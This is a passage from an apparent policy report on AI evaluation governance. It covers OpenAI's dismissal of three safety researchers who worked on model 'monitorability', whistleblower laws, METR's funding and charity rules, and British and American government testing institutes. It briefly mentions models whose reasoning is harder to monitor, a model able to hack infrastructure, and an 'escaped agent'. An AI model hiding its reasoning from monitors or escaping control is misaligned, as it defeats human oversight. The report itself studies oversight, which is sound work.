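Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead the team that prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

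All three wanted to preserve "monitorability", the ability to follow a model's reasoning. Over the summer Balesni and others drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to adopt designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal that he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation.

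On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to the Journal, its security staff questioned the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

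On October 1 OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", including in work with an external evaluator, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. In a longer statement on October 9, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, in a statement KJZZ republished, that the three had violated policies more than once. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not explain more specifically what they had done.

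The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, but gave him nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. In their October 8 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they were working on it.

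Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

OpenAI also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him as an employee, declined to comment on the dismissals.

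Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company with secrets worth billions of dollars has good reason to investigate a leak, and disappearing messages make it harder to clear anyone of suspicion. But according to Korbak, many people in Silicon Valley use disappearing messages as an ordinary security precaution. OpenAI has not published any evidence that the three leaked anything, though doing so might reveal the information it wants to protect.

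### After the dismissals

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Balesni gave a similar account and said staff feared their phones would be searched. Both men are in a dispute with OpenAI and are reporting what others told them, so their accounts are modest evidence of how its staff behave. Still, an employee who saw Korbak lose his job would have reason to be careful with METR.

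On October 31, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. In the same letter, which has no legal force, they asked him to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November. The three had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outsiders. OpenAI's list of approved employees is fairly clear. Someone on it should know that she can talk to Apollo Research, but everyone else has more reason than before to keep quiet.

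### Would California's whistleblower law protect them?

California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". All three would probably qualify. OpenAI could argue that studying a risk is different from being responsible for it, but that would be hard to argue about people it had assigned to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

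The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its own published framework.

The law also limits whom she can tell. She can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her at the company, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Telling an outside evaluator or a journalist does not count, nor does posting on X.

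If OpenAI dismissed Korbak because of what he told METR, SB 53 probably gives him no claim, even if what he said was true and important. California's older and broader whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may not help either. It covers employees in any job, but like SB 53, it protects reports to public bodies and to people with authority inside the company.

Korbak's own explanation for his firing would give him a better legal case. He says OpenAI told him the problem was METR, but he believes it fired him for spending months raising concerns about monitorability (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). If he raised those concerns with his managers, he took them to a recipient the law recognises.

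He would still have to show that the concerns were serious enough. SB 53 counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk, but only if it could contribute to harm above the law's high threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. A general worry about designs that companies might adopt may be too vague. A warning about a model already in use would be more specific, and Korbak had worked on why models of Astra's class had become harder to monitor.

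Balesni could make a similar argument about his conversations with the board member and the executive, though he was proposing an agreement for the whole industry rather than reporting a danger in one model. Wang's best-known warnings were public, so she would need to find earlier ones she made internally. None of them can rely on the open letter, because they wrote it after OpenAI dismissed them.

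SB 53 makes motive easier for employees to prove than it usually is. An employee has to show only that her protected report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would point to its leak investigation and to the hundreds of employees who signed a public petition on pacing. The researchers would point out that OpenAI never gave them its reasons in writing.

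Employees who want to avoid this argument should probably use the channels the law provides. Large developers must let employees report dangers internally and anonymously, and must update the person who reported every month. An employee with evidence about the Hugging Face attack could also have gone to the attorney general, who was already investigating OpenAI in September. SB 53 would have protected the employee from retaliation if she reasonably believed that the evidence showed a breach of the law.

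### The federal bill and the EU directive

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It appears still to be a bill. It would cover employees in any role and independent contractors, and would protect reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Successful claimants could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights.

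The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers almost anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through work, including job applicants, former staff and people who work for a company's contractors. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. If a worker shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. European law would be unlikely to help the three researchers, who worked for an American company, but it could help staff in the European offices of OpenAI or Anthropic.

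| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Workers, contractors' staff, applicants, former staff and others |
| Subject of the report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breach of federal law, unaddressed danger, or a security weakness | Breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
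| Recipients | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority to act | Federal authorities, Congress, and people in the company with authority to act | The company's reporting channel, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| Is an outside evaluator a listed recipient? | No | No | Not unless the company has appointed one to run its channel |

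The directive allows a worker to go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, usually within three months. She may do so sooner if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. A private conversation with METR would not count as going public. But the directive lets a company hire an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer chose an evaluator to do this, the developer's European staff could speak to that evaluator with legal protection.

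None of the three laws treats a conversation with an evaluator as whistleblowing by default. Legislators generally want whistleblowers to go to someone who can prosecute a company or order it to change, and an evaluator can do neither. But an evaluator may be the only person outside the company who would understand that a drop in monitorability was dangerous.

### A conversation in the developer's office

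Suppose the three-person nonprofit is testing a monitoring system at a developer's office. Over coffee, an engineer tells one of them that the company has been ignoring alerts from a different system, outside the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues list such disclosures among the developers' worries, because staff may tell visitors things they have never told management. Von Arx sees these conversations as a way for evaluators to find their blind spots.

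In California, the engineer took a risk by telling the nonprofit about the alerts, because SB 53 does not protect him for doing so. It could have protected him if he had told the attorney general, provided his job was covered and the alerts concerned a catastrophic risk or a promise in the company's framework.

The evaluator isn't the developer's employee, so SB 53 doesn't protect her either. She might count as a contractor under the federal bill, but that would be harder to argue if the developer wasn't paying her. Her contract probably forbids her to repeat what she has heard. American trade secrets law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but the developer might still be able to sue her for breach of contract. Before starting work, she should therefore ask for a clause confirming that she may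 report to the authorities.

If the company was planning to sell shares and had misled investors about its monitoring, she could also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission's rules forbid anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to it.

She could protect the engineer by asking the developer for the other system's alert records without saying why, but in a small team the request alone might identify him. It would help if the contract barred the company from punishing staff for answering an evaluator's questions honestly, particularly if employees could enforce that term themselves. California's legislature could go further by adding registered auditors to the recipients listed in SB 53. The law would then protect the engineer if he told a registered auditor what he can now safely tell only the government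 or his own company.

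## METR's funding and the rules on nonprofit money

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. It relies on donors to pay for its work. American charity law affects which services a donor-funded evaluator can sell, how many donors it needs and how much it can spend trying to influence legislation.

### Where METR's money comes from

In 2024 METR received $13,603,035 in contributions, which was 99.7% of its income, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The rest was investment income, and none came from fees. METR spent $8,234,524, about half of it on pay. Its net assets at the end of the year equalled the year's surplus of $5.4 million, so these were probably its first accounts as a separate charity.

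METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $17 million, its share of $38 million for joint work with the research institute RAND. That share was more than METR's total income for 2024, so at least some of it must have arrived in another year.

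On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million of 2024, but donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's tax filing for 2026, which will show how much has arrived, isn't due until 2027.

At METR's 2024 rate of spending, $71 million would last more than eight years. METR will probably spend the money much faster, because it competes with AI companies for staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent rather than money.

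METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* says it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. A paid contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks supplies a small part of its income. Charities generally leave donated services out of the income they report to the tax authorities, so the 2024 figures probably don't include METR's free use of developers' models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the filing how much METR's work would cost if developers charged for that use.

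METR has tightened its rules on individual donors. Barnes once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from some employees of AI companies, but not senior decision-makers, and wanted these gifts to make up less than half of its funding. According to its *Why donate?* page, METR now refuses any donation made by a frontier company's employees or at their direction. As worded, the ban doesn't cover former employees or people who own shares in an AI company without working there.

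### Can a charity charge for testing?

METR is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It pays no income tax on money related to its mission, and its American donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it must serve a recognised purpose, such as science or education, and can't distribute profits to private owners.

A charity can charge fees, but an evaluator that mainly sold tests to developers could have trouble qualifying as one. Under Treasury regulations, scientific research does not include the ordinary testing of products as part of a commercial operation. In 1968 the Internal Revenue Service refused charitable status to a nonprofit that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, because such trials were a normal part of the companies' business. The tests that a developer commissions before releasing a model look rather similar to those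 drug trials.

An evaluator could argue that it serves the public by studying poorly understood risks and publishing what it finds. Publication helps because the regulations treat research as serving the public if its results are freely available. A contract that lets the developer keep the results secret therefore weakens the evaluator's tax position as well as its credibility.

"Testing for public safety" is also a recognised purpose under section 501(c)(3) and seems to fit AI evaluators, but donors cannot deduct gifts to an organisation that qualifies only on this ground. Evaluators that depend on wealthy American donors therefore have good reason to present themselves as research or educational bodies.

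A charity that earns fees from work unrelated to its purpose normally pays 21% corporate income tax on the profit, and it can lose its tax exemption if that work becomes too large. Some evaluators are ordinary companies, so these rules don't apply to them. Vals AI, which measures how models perform on tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. Its investors will expect a financial return, which METR's donors can't receive.

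### The public-support test

Most 501(c)(3) organisations would rather be public charities than private foundations, which face stricter rules and effectively can't lobby. A research nonprofit usually qualifies as a public charity if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. Each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the nonprofit's total support, though the total includes the gifts in full. Grants from American governments and other public charities normally count entirely as public support.

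Suppose the three-person nonprofit raises $2 million over five years. A private foundation gives $1.7 million, and thirty individuals give $10,000 each. The foundation's gift counts as public support only up to $40,000, which is 2% of the total. Adding the individuals' $300,000 brings public support to $340,000, or 17%.

The nonprofit has failed the one-third test. It can still qualify as a public charity with more than 10% public support if it convinces the IRS that it behaves like one, for example by raising money continuously from a wide range of people and having a board that represents the community. If the $1.7 million had come from another public charity, the nonprofit would have passed easily, provided the original donors hadn't earmarked the money for it.

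The test is therefore a poor measure of independence. Gifts to METR from the Packard Foundation, a private foundation, are subject to the 2% limit, while gifts from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a public charity, normally count in full. This difference is unrelated to which donor might try to influence METR's findings.

New charities get five years before the IRS judges them on their actual support, as long as they could reasonably expect to pass the public support test. METR is probably still in that period. Heavy dependence on one funder is common among AI nonprofits. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists a single $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Funders* shows about $12 million more from the same source since March 2025. How much of this counts as public support would depend on which legal entity made the grants.

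The nonprofit described at the beginning can accept both a foundation grant and free credits from a developer and remain a charity. The public-support calculation generally excludes donated credits, and they don't affect the nonprofit's tax status unless its work mainly benefits the developer. That status doesn't depend on whether the developer could end the project by withdrawing the credits.

### Lobbying and elections

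A 501(c)(3) organisation may not support or oppose a candidate for public office. METR could publish evidence about a bill sponsored by a senator, but it couldn't tell voters to re-elect her. Its employees can campaign in their own time if they don't use METR's name or money.

Charities may lobby within limits. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of their activities, a phrase with no fixed meaning. Public charities can avoid this uncertainty by opting for a numerical limit under section 501(h). They may then spend 20% of their first $500,000 of annual expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million.

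For an organisation that spends $13.6 million a year, the limit is

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + (5% × $12.1 million) = $830,000.

METR received $13.6 million in 2024 but spent $8.2 million, and its lobbying limit would have been about $562,000 based on that spending. Any public charity reaches the $1 million maximum once it spends $17 million, so a very large organisation can spend only a small share of its budget on lobbying. The three-person nonprofit, with a budget of $600,000, could spend $115,000, or 19%.

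A charity can spend only a quarter of its lobbying allowance on urging the public to contact legislators. If it exceeds its limit, it pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if its spending averages more than 150% of the limit over four years.

Much of what evaluators tell governments doesn't count as lobbying. The limit covers attempts to influence legislation, so it doesn't apply to METR's comments on the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rules for AI developers. Technical advice to a legislative committee is also exempt if the committee asked for it in writing. That exception would normally cover testimony such as METR president Chris Painter's to the Senate in September 2026. An evaluator that drafted a bill on its own initiative and urged senators to vote for it would be lobbying.

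British charities have no equivalent spending formula. Under the Charity Commission's guidance, a charity in England and Wales can campaign to change the law if this supports its charitable purpose, but campaigning can't become its only continuing activity. It can't support a political party or candidate. In the period before an election, it may also have to register with the Electoral Commission if it spends enough on activity that could reasonably be seen as intended to influence voters. The British approach gives a small safety charity more freedom to campaign but less certainty about the limit.

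### Grants from governments

A government grant can make an evaluator less dependent on private donors, although governments often raise part of the money from the same sources. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on how to keep AI systems under control and make them act as their developers intend. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business contributed computing power. The other partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic.

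By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Microsoft had also joined. The institute announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned a second round for the summer. Applicants had to propose research that fitted the fund's alignment agenda, so the fund wouldn't suit a group that wanted to audit a company's security practices.

OpenAI's contribution is hard to classify. The institute selects the grant recipients, so a mathematician who wins a grant to study how to supervise powerful models doesn't owe it to OpenAI. But an evaluator that refuses all company money would have to decide whether OpenAI's contribution rules out applying. METR lists the institute among its funders but doesn't name the programme that paid.

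The US National Science Foundation funds university research on computer security and trust through its SaTC 2.0 programme, which can cover attacks on AI models. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, partly funded an earlier programme on safe machine learning. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a further research programme on how models work internally, how to control them and how to protect them from attack.

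The US government can cancel a research grant after awarding it. In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand, many because they no longer matched its priorities. Recipients also can't use federal grants for lobbying, and an organisation that spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year needs a special audit.

The European Research Council gives individual scientists between about €1.5 million and €2.5 million over five years to work on any subject, including AI safety. Recipients need a host institution in the EU or an associated country such as the UK. For evaluators, contracts with the AI Office may be more useful. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on AI safety, divided by type of risk. A contractor has to deliver what the Commission ordered, so it has less freedom than the holder of a research grant.

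### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Advocacy can also expose a nonprofit to legal costs. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and in 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena organisations that had criticised the plan. NBC News counted at least seven. One was Encode, a small AI policy group that had filed a brief in the case and campaigned for California's SB 53.

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner to serve the subpoena. It covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while SB 53 was before the legislature.

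Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are normal in litigation and that Encode had chosen to enter the case. He said that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, said publicly that the company's conduct troubled him.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Elon Musk, its opponent in court, was secretly funding its critics, but that doesn't explain why it needed Encode's messages about a state safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who also received a subpoena, said he would readily have confirmed that Musk was not a funder, but OpenAI demanded far more, including his organisation's communications with journalists and congressional offices.

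Under federal rules, the recipient can object in writing, and the company must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Courts in California also recognise that the First Amendment can protect a campaign group's internal discussions. But a nonprofit generally needs a lawyer to use these protections. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the subpoena, a problem that would remain even if OpenAI never obtained any documents.

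In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, and suggested that its political activity in the United States might have required it to register as a foreign agent. No enforcement action appears to have followed. A foreign grant alone doesn't make an American evaluator a foreign agent, because the law covers people who act at a foreign body's request or under its direction or control.

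### Four ways to pay an evaluator

| Source of money | Independence | Scale | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client fees | Weak, since the developer can hire someone else | Potentially very large | Lasts as long as the client is satisfied |
| Philanthropy | No payment from the developer, but donors may have ties to AI companies | Tens of millions of dollars for a leading group | Depends on a few donors |
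| Pooled fund or levy | Strong, if developers can't choose who gets the money | Large if the law makes payment compulsory | Good under a statute, poor if voluntary |
| Government | Free of the developer, but open to political pressure | Large in a few countries | Can change with a budget or an election |

Client fees could grow the fastest. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their embedded evaluations, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024. Anthropic said that it was paying directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

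Philanthropy removes direct payment by AI companies, but critics doubt that it makes evaluators independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among AI companies, members of the AI Evaluator Forum and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, and both groups are among the four now examining OpenAI. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

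METR's policy is to judge conflicts of interest by whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks such an outsider would, and compares the evaluators to an environmental group funded by a charity with oil money. His evidence shows that the connections exist, but not that any donor changed a report. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming findings, while one with Anthropic shares might prefer reassuring ones about Anthropic. METR could answer part of the criticism by extending its ban on donations from AI companies' employees to cover people with large investments in those companies.

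A pooled fund would keep assessors from being paid directly by the company they examine. The idea has an industrial precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which now certify products ranging from cars to medical devices.

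Boiler owners had a strong reason to pay, because an explosion could destroy their own property. An AI system may mainly harm strangers, so each developer would be tempted to let its competitors pay for a voluntary fund. A levy would prevent this. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million a year, more than twice METR's spending in 2024. California's proposed surcharge on audits is a kind of levy, but the money would go to public computing rather than to evaluators.

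Someone would still have to distribute the money. If the developers controlled the fund's board, they could cut off a critical evaluator's funding together instead of one at a time. A board of safety researchers might favour their friends, since the field is small. Government funding has a similar problem, because an official may not want to pay for a report that embarrasses a company the government is courting.

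### How far the comparison with bond ratings holds

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI auditing could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage-backed bonds could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Many top-rated bonds later collapsed.

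In a 2012 study, John Jiang and colleagues found evidence that payment affected ratings even before those bonds existed. They compared ratings of the same corporate bonds by Moody's, which started charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's, which charged investors until 1974. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying, and its ratings rose to about the same level once it charged borrowers too.

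The comparison fits a company that pays Accenture or Vals AI better than it fits METR, which has no fee to lose. But METR can still lose its access to unreleased models, and a ban on payment that depends on the result, like the one in SB 813, wouldn't prevent that.

A favourable evaluation is also worth less to an AI company than a top rating was to a bond seller. Many pension funds and banks could hold only highly rated bonds, or had to keep more capital against the others, so a better rating brought in buyers immediately. No law yet requires AI companies to get an evaluator's approval before releasing a model. If legislators change that, companies will have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. California's agency has recommended such a requirement, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, might introduce one.

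Mistakes are also harder to detect in AI evaluation than in credit rating. A rating agency can eventually compare its grades with the number of borrowers who defaulted. If an evaluator says a model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon and nobody builds one, she may have been right, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. An evaluator who is slightly too lenient could therefore keep a good reputation for years.

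Congress came close to stopping sellers from shopping for bond ratings in 2010, when the Senate voted for an amendment to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex bonds. In the final law, Congress replaced the amendment with a study and left the decision largely to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has never introduced such a system. The commission did adopt a weaker rule that requires sellers to make any information they give the agency they hired available to other agencies, so that those agencies can publish their own ratings.

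Something similar might work for AI without a new fund. The researchers who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. A lenient report would then be riskier for an evaluator, because another group could contradict it. But somebody would have to pay for the second evaluation. An unrequested bond rating takes an analyst and some documents, while evaluating a frontier model takes weeks of specialist work and a great deal of computing power.

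## The British and American government institutes that test by agreement

A government can pay for a second evaluation and give its testers secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit would never see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models from the main Western developers, often before release. Unlike the European Commission, neither can demand access to a model. They need the developer's consent and sometimes, as AISI found in September 2026, the White House's.

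### Two institutes without a statute

The UK government set up AISI around the AI safety summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute is part of a government department rather than a separate legal body, so ministers can change its remit without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Its original task was to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). Under the new remit, set out in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team working on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't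 change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias from its remit.

The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit and placed it in NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised the institute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A later secretary could therefore presumably close it without going to Congress.

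Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, far less than the £66 million a year that funds AISI and its technical staff. A House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for three years.

### How a testing agreement works

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

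Under such an agreement, a developer typically gives the institute a nearly finished model before release. The institute tests it, mainly for risks to national security, and tells the developer privately what it found. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. According to an article from CEPA, an American think tank, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The example shows that an institute can get weaknesses fixed without legal powers, though the article's author holds a policy fellowship from Google, whose models AISI also tests.

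AISI publishes some of its results, but no law requires it to. Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK (2026) complain in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* that results go undisclosed and that companies can reject them. Outsiders can't tell how many reports AISI has kept private, or whether their findings were worse than the published ones.

Confidentiality also limits what an institute could share with the three-person nonprofit. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. In Britain, a company could sue over a breach of confidence. The nonprofit can give an institute its findings, but it can't expect to see the institute's unless the developer agrees. It can still learn from AISI's methods, because AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations.

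### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. About 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. In August 2025 TIME reported that AISI had received the model only after its release.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI. That could be true even though AISI got the model late. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to assess risks before release and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but they didn't promise any government an early copy. The commitments also mention a company's home government, which for Google is the US government.

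Google faced no penalty because it had no legal duty to AISI. The letter embarrassed the company, and embarrassment is about the only sanction available when a developer refuses access. It works less well if the company doesn't mind bad publicity in Britain or if another government has asked it to refuse.

### When Washington asks developers to wait

CEPA reports that in spring 2026 AISI was the only tester outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided was too dangerous for general release. Within a week AISI published a warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure.

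On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a House of Commons committee that nobody outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a US official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of Astra appears to conflict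 with this policy, unless American testers had already finished testing it.

The White House apparently made a request rather than an order. But earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the companies had reason to expect an order if they refused.

AISI's access seems to have recovered quickly. On October 12 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the earlier access as "blocked", though ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the new access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any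 outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### What a statute would add

Working without a statute let AISI start quickly. CEPA says that hiring from DeepMind and other leading developers helped it win companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its success to early political will, "freedom to operate", funding and talent. Companies may also be franker with testers who can't fine them. If AISI could block a release, developers might send lawyers to meetings that only engineers now attend.

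Testing by agreement depends on political will, which can disappear. A minister changed AISI's remit in a day, and AISI may have lost access to several models because of a request from Washington. PauseAI UK wants Parliament to put AISI on a statutory footing, require it to evaluate every model before release, and give it the power to delay or block a release.

Parliament could pass a law protecting AISI's existence, budget and independence without giving it power over developers. That should preserve most of the trust between the institute and developers, and it resembles the Labour government's original plan to make the institute an arm's-length body.

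Compulsory testing would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google wanted to sell the model in Britain. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. British law can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it can't easily make an American company export a model that the American government wants to keep in the country.

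### British plans for legislation

The UK government announced in July 2024 that it intended to regulate the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider making pre-release testing compulsory if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The committee also wanted a single AI regulator. That regulator might take up the work on bias that AISI gave up in 2025.

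The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a more drastic bill, which the nonprofit ControlAI drafted. It would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could seriously damage British security by overriding or evading human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The Commons was due to debate it on November 13, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

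The government's own plans are more modest. In October Narayan promised to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she also pointed out that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that an AI system attacks. In that case, AISI would hear about an escaped agent from its victims, who may know very little about it.

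### Federal action in the United States

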